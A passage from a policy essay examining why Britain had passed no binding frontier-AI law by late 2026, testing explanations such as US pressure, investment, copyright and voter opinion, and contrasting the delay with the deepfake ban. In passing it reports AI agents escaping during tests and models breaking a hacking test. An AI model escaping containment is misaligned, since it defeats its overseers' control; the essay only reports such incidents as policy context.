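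These limits matter because losing access to a model could do severe harm. Constantin noted the Institute's finding that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. If attackers abroad can use such tools and British hospitals and banks cannot, Britain becomes less safe. Even a small chance that companies would leave is therefore a reason to choose the terms of a law carefully, so Reynolds doesn't need to show that they probably would. But that chance doesn't rule out a law that lets British customers have a model after a short wait.

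### Early access for the Institute

Officials also feared that a new regulator could make the Institute lose its early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited. If that happened, British customers might still get every model, but the government's testers would see them later or learn less from them.

This fear has some basis. A company can give the testers far more than a law is likely to require, such as its engineers' time, an early version of the model or candid answers about its weaknesses. If it expects to be fined for what the testers find, its lawyers may tell it to hand over only the legal minimum, as late as the law allows. A separate regulator, which the Tony Blair Institute had favoured for this reason, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because companies would assume that the regulator and the testers shared information.

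But the officials were comparing the law with voluntary access, which had never been secure. In May 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons technology committee, called on the next government to publicly name any developers that did not submit their models, according to WiredGov. This would have been an easy way to put pressure on companies without a law, but Labour did not publish a list after it came to power.

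In May 2026 a minister told Parliament, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the Institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. That engagement was a success for the voluntary approach, but after the interruption in September nobody could assume it would last.

A legal duty would require any company that wanted to sell in Britain to provide a minimum level of this access, including developers that now share nothing. It might also make developers that already share everything more guarded. Which effect matters more depends on the companies. The voluntary approach was easier to defend in 2024, because the Institute needed to learn how to test and the developers could teach it. By late 2026 the Institute had far more experience, and the case for some guaranteed access was stronger.

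Reynolds and the officials may also have overestimated how willing the industry was to punish Britain. A company that had publicly asked for British legislation, as OpenAI had, would find it awkward to leave the country over a modest law.

### An international code would still need a British law

Ministers preferred an international agreement. They hoped to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter reported that Burnham was seeking agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. It also reported that he had kept open the possibility of introducing protections in Britain before the talks ended, which was a more flexible position than Reynolds's.

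Alongside its report, the committee also asked for evidence on how Britain could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Joint action would deal with much of Reynolds's objection, because a developer that might leave one medium-sized country would lose far more by leaving ten or twenty. Companies could also run one set of tests that every member accepted. Britain could start with the European Union, Canada, Japan or any others willing to adopt the same duty, rather than wait for all the G20's members, and invite the United States and China to join later.

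However, a G20 agreement would not normally bind any company. The group works by consensus, has no court or inspectors, and issues declarations that are political promises between governments. A Manchester Compact of this kind could improve on the Bletchley and Seoul texts by setting out exactly who gets which model and when. A developer could still refuse to take part, and the British government would have no more power over it than before.

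A convention would be stronger because it would bind the countries that joined, but it would not give the Institute a right to demand a model from OpenAI or Google. Under the British constitution, a treaty that ministers sign doesn't change people's or companies' legal duties until Parliament passes a law to give it effect. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, and more than two years later it had no Act on frontier AI.

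An international code could therefore settle what a British law should contain and reduce the risk of passing one, but ministers would need legislation to enforce it. If they waited for a final agreement before starting work on a bill, companies might not face a legal duty until well after 2027. Ministers could avoid some of this delay by consulting on a draft during the talks, or by asking Parliament to pass an Act whose testing duty would begin once enough other countries had adopted the same duty.

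A law might also help Britain in the negotiations. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, proposed enforcing the commitments companies had already made on testing and openness with government, and argued that this would give Britain more leverage internationally. Other governments could see how the rules worked and copy them. But moving first could backfire if the Trump administration took the law as a provocation and refused to discuss a common code. A consultation would be less likely to provoke that reaction.

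## Explanations for the delay, tested against the record

Reynolds's fear of losing access to frontier models was the latest explanation for Britain's lack of a law. Ministers, journalists and researchers had already pointed to pressure from Washington, the search for AI investment, the copyright dispute, changes of minister, doubt about what the law should contain, and weak pressure from voters. All six probably contributed, but they would have delayed the bill at different times, so the dates help show which mattered most.

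### Studying a risk and compelling companies

Political will can be defined, in a way anyone can check, as a government's readiness to use scarce resources for an aim it has stated. People often say a government lacks political will when they mean only that it hasn't done what they wanted. Ministers have limited money, parliamentary time, and goodwill with companies and allies. Studying the risks of AI mostly takes money, while compelling companies to submit their models for testing takes parliamentary time and probably uses up some goodwill. A government can therefore be keen to study a risk but reluctant to compel anyone.

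The Conservatives had done the same before Labour. In late 2023 MPs asked Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill that session. She said no, and added that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety", according to UK Parliament's transcript. Her claim had some basis, since the first £100 million for the Institute greatly exceeded what the European Union and the United States gave their equivalents, as Ritchie and colleagues note.

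Labour kept funding the Institute, and it grew. Buckley (2024) told techUK's members in *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* that it had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the Institute's testing, research and technical standards. In December 2026, Metreweli put the budget at £80 million a year.

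These are small sums for a government. For 2025–26, DSIT (2025) asked Parliament for about £15.7 billion, so the Institute accounted for roughly £1 in every £240 of its department's planned spending. ARIA, the research agency that Clifford chaired, was due to get £184 million, nearly three times as much as the Institute. Still, the Institute's technical staff more than tripled under Labour, even though the technology secretary changed and the government was short of money, which is good evidence that the government wanted to study the risks.

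The government seems much less willing to compel companies. Labour's two King's Speeches together set out more than 70 planned bills, none of which would have required a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. A good explanation for the delay has to account for both parts of this record.

### Washington and the search for investment

If deference to the United States were the main cause, the bill should have moved forward under Joe Biden and stalled after Donald Trump won the election of 5 November 2024. The postponement reported in February 2025 fits that pattern well, as does the Institute's new name, which Ritchie and colleagues think may reflect "a desire to align messaging with US allies".

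The bill was already missing from the King's Speech in July 2024, when Biden was president and a government that simply wanted to follow Washington would have had a reason to introduce it quickly. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the training and safety testing of any system more advanced than those that existed at the time, and Labour had promised something similar in opposition. Kyle also promised legislation at the Financial Times conference on 6 November, the day after Americans voted, and again to MPs in December, when he knew who the next president would be.

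Ministers also had an alternative to following Trump. *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), a comment published by the foreign policy think tank Chatham House days before the Paris summit, predicted that American withdrawal would leave a gap in the leadership of AI safety and urged Britain and the European Union to fill it. American pressure probably explains why ministers put off the bill in early 2025, but not why there was no bill to begin with. That pressure became a more direct obstacle in September 2026, when the Institute's access seemed to depend on the White House.

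The search for investment fits more of the dates. It would have made ministers cautious from their first weeks in office, whoever was president, and they seem to have been. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have held back in July 2024 because it feared losing overseas investment, particularly from the United States. Kyle said at about that time that he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that ministers should show "a bit of sense of humility". According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, he also reassured executives at Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta soon after he took office that the bill would be limited in scope.

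Starmer went further in January 2025, when he introduced the AI Opportunities Action Plan by promising a British approach "that will test AI long before we regulate". This was a week before Trump's inauguration and about six weeks after Kyle had told MPs about the short bill. "Long before" is hard to reconcile with a bill that ministers had meant to publish by Christmas. The same month, the government replaced the head of the competition regulator because it found the regulator's plans for promoting growth inadequate.

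Ministers had unusually strong reasons to want the AI companies' help. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and no tax rises for working people, and its own rules limited borrowing. AI offered another way to improve public services, and the Tony Blair Institute had estimated that it could save up to £40 billion a year. AI was Labour's main hope for making public services cheaper, and the companies it had promised to regulate were likely to supply the technology.

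This dependence had increased by October 2026. The new AI Biosecurity Lab was to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits gave ministers another reason to avoid a dispute with the two companies, although they cost the companies less than their face value and nothing suggests that either company asked for lighter regulation in return.

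Ministers could have delayed the bill for fear of losing investment even if that fear was exaggerated. Ritchie and colleagues argue that most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it, not from developing it, so light rules for a few developers should do little economic harm. Delay can also put investors off. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that after the King's Speech of May 2026, industry groups welcomed the plan for sandboxes but warned that businesses still lacked clarity.

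Investment explains why ministers were cautious about frontier AI, but over harm to children they were willing to upset some of the companies that develop it. They confronted xAI over Grok and banned under-16s from social media, which directly affects Meta, another AI developer.

### Copyright and changes of minister

The copyright dispute accounts for about nine months of the delay, from June 2025 to March 2026, when safety and copyright shared a planned bill. But the safety bill had already missed the 2024 King's Speech and its end-of-year target before anyone combined the two. After ministers shelved their copyright plan in March 2026, they could have introduced the safety rules alone in May. They didn't, which suggests that copyright was not the only cause of the delay.

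Turnover doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the policy changed under Kyle, the minister who made it. Both postponements happened during his fourteen months as technology secretary. On 10 July 2025, while he was still in the job, an MP asked whether he planned to give the Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark replied in writing a week later, calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and describing the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. In October, after Kendall had taken over, a peer asked whether the Institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer for the government.

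Reorganising departments doesn't explain much of the delay either. DSIT (2026) lists four changes to its responsibilities that the government announced in 2025. They concerned cyber security, the space agency, the body that subsidises rural broadband, and severe space weather. None moved responsibility for frontier AI. Burnham's abolition of DSIT in 2026 was far more disruptive, but by then the bill was about two years late.

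The Institute also changed directors but kept growing under all three. Ollie Ilott was director in 2024; Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director at the end of 2025; and Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Turnover in government may still have made it easier for Labour to drop the bill, because neither Kendall nor Burnham had personally promised it to MPs.

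### What voters wanted

Polls suggest that most people liked the idea of a frontier AI law, but there is much less evidence that many would have changed their vote over it. Dropping the law would have been a bigger risk for ministers if voters had strongly wanted it.

Public opinion of AI was fairly hopeful when Labour took office. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) summarised a poll of more than 2,000 adults by Public First for a technology think tank. Respondents were more likely than not to expect AI to improve their own lives, their careers, the economy and society, and their most common feeling about it was curiosity. However, 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment.

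The public then became more pessimistic about AI. In September 2025 the Tony Blair Institute found that 38% of Britons saw AI as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity, according to Lewis Silkin's *What the UK thinks about AI* (2025). Opinium polled the public for King's College London from 16 to 22 April 2026, as described in the college's *AI and the future of work*. Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. One in five expected it to cause civil unrest, according to the college's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

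These surveys asked different questions, so their percentages can't be treated as a trend. But they all point the same way, as does YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of public warnings in September 2026. That month, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI "ending all human life" was realistic or unrealistic. That question can measure whether people take the danger seriously, but not how likely they think it is or what they would give up to prevent it. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five Britons said in October that they were not fans of the AI giants, though YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week.

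Some polls suggest overwhelming support for regulation. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, from September 2025, cites YouGov figures showing that nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator. Three-quarters wanted statutory powers for the Institute, 90% wanted companies to get approval before training frontier models, and 96% wanted audits of powerful systems. The newspaper gave no sample size or question wording, and it is odd that more people apparently wanted audits than a regulator. Perhaps YouGov put some questions only to people who already favoured regulation. It is also easier to support audits when the question leaves out their cost.

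Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* is better evidence because its participants had to weigh safety against economic opportunity in six areas of policy. It combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 UK adults, and found that the public overwhelmingly favoured more active regulation and that views on AI were "increasingly shaping how people vote". This is the best evidence against the idea that ministers could safely ignore the subject. But people who tell a researcher that an issue affects their vote may still choose a party for its record on prices or hospitals.

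Public action on the issue was more limited. In May 2025 someone started a petition to let the Institute evaluate models before their release in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures in an early count and projected a final total of 84. A petition to ban generative AI from creative work had 3,199 at the same point. Neither was near the 10,000 needed for a government response. The gap suggests that even people angry about AI seldom had the Institute's legal status in mind, though a badly publicised petition is a crude measure of opinion.

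Voters didn't expect much of government on AI either, and a party loses less by breaking a promise few people expected it to keep. An earlier YouGov poll, *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, found that only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could handle AI.

The public also worried mainly about work, which a duty to test models for weapons and cyberattacks would hardly affect. Ministers responded to that worry in the Treasury's October package, which included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. After the summer's incidents they also added the agent clause to the cyber security bill, so rising concern had some effect. Yet Reynolds rejected compulsory testing in December. Weak electoral pressure helps explain why ministers felt able to wait in 2024 and 2025, but it explains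 their refusal at the end of 2026 less well.

### The campaign in Parliament

MPs and peers were more persistent than voters. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 of them, from several parties, had backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, had complained to City AM in September 2025 that there was "still no bill in sight" after more than a year of Labour government.

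The hundred supporters were less than a tenth of the members of the two Houses. Labour also had a large majority in the Commons, so even a sizeable group of its own MPs could not have forced a bill on ministers. With no government AI bill to amend, the campaign's supporters had to rely on debates, select committees, private members' bills and, from 2026, amendments to the cyber security bill.

The creative industries had more leverage in Parliament than supporters of frontier regulation, because Baroness Kidron could attach their demands to a data bill that the government needed and threaten to hold it up. Supporters of frontier regulation won nothing comparable to the legal deadline that she and her allies secured for the copyright report.

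### The other half of the manifesto sentence

Labour promised in a single sentence of its 2024 manifesto to regulate frontier AI and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Both promises therefore had the same starting date, government and parliamentary session.

| | Ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | Binding rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Law when Labour took office | It was already an offence to share them without consent | None |
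| First bill | The data bill, from early 2025 | None published |
| Royal assent | 19 June 2025 | None by 6 December 2026 |
| In force | Early 2026 | No date |

Ministers first planned to create the deepfake offence in their Crime and Policing Bill. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who had introduced her own bill on the subject, pressed them to act sooner through the data bill, which was further along in Parliament. Labour enacted this half of its promise within a year of the election, when the data bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act. The Act makes it a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

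Even then, ministers took more than six months to bring the offence into force, and they acted only after Grok's images had caused a scandal. Labour was not always quick to act on domestic harms, and moved when a determined campaigner or a public outcry pushed it.

The deepfake ban was also far easier to write. The Online Safety Act had already made it a crime to share such images, and the Conservatives had proposed an offence of creating them before the election interrupted their bill. Parliament only had to extend a law that courts and police understood, without setting a threshold for computing power or creating a new regulator. Deepfake victims could also describe what had happened to them, whereas nobody has yet been harmed by a biological weapon made with a frontier model's help.

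Above all, the deepfake ban applied to people in Britain who make fake nude pictures. They can't threaten to withdraw from the British market, and no foreign government is likely to defend them. A testing duty would fall on a few companies, mostly American, whose investment and products ministers wanted. By the definition of political will given earlier, the deepfake ban used some parliamentary time but almost no goodwill.

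The Grok case made this difference less clear, because ministers confronted an American company anyway, though under an existing law. Parallel Parliament records that, a week after the King's Speech of May 2026, Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the Institute's pre-release work had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of those images were illegal, that the government would enforce the law "very robustly", and that conversations about further policy were continuing.

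His answer sums up the difference in Labour's record. The government was willing to punish people and companies for harm that AI had already caused, but much less willing to make developers show what their models could do before any harm occurred. Ministers also found room for AI offences in bills about other things, which weakens the idea that Parliament was simply too busy.

### The case for waiting

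The most respectable of the six explanations is that ministers were unsure what to put into law. In 2024 nobody knew how to write a good frontier AI law, and one passed that year might have imposed the wrong duties.

In 2024, for example, most proposals used a threshold of training computation to decide which models to cover. Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the computation used to train the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024, so any fixed threshold would soon have covered models that were no longer unusual. Developers then began to release reasoning models, which do better when they use more computation to answer a question. Such a model can become more capable without passing a threshold that counts only training.

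Kyle's planned duties might have become outdated too, because a law about public releases might not have covered the agents that escaped during tests in 2026. Such a law might also have made companies less open with the Institute in its early days. Starmer's promise to test long before regulating was defensible if the testing was going to inform a law.

These arguments are strong against writing detailed rules in 2024, but weaker against a short Act that would have created a duty to give the Institute access and left the details to regulations. The Tony Blair Institute had recommended a similar division between Act and regulations that September. Ritchie and colleagues later proposed three broad obligations that would require developers to keep risks tolerable, protect their models from theft and give regulators relevant information. A regulator could change what these meant in practice as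 the technology changed.

They also suggested a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest existing model. If the largest model used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If a later model used ten times as much, the threshold would rise tenfold without a new Act. They would add other measures, such as how many people use a model or whether it has particularly dangerous abilities, because a moving threshold would not solve the problem of reasoning models.

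In October 2026, the government asked Parliament to pass the AI agent clause and left the definitions for later, accepting the main drawback of a flexible Act. Since ministers were willing to legislate this way for agents that escape, they can't easily argue that uncertainty prevented them from doing the same for model testing.

The missing consultation is stronger evidence against this explanation. If doubt about the bill's contents had been the main obstacle, ministers would have wanted to ask developers, researchers and critics how to resolve it. Kyle promised in July 2024 to do that "shortly". A consultation would have taken no parliamentary time and bound no company, and ministers ran one on copyright, where they were also unsure what to do. By the spring of 2026 the Institute had been testing models for about two years and, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, had secured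 access agreements with the major frontier developers. Ministers therefore had much better evidence than in 2024 about which duties would work, but they had still not published a draft.
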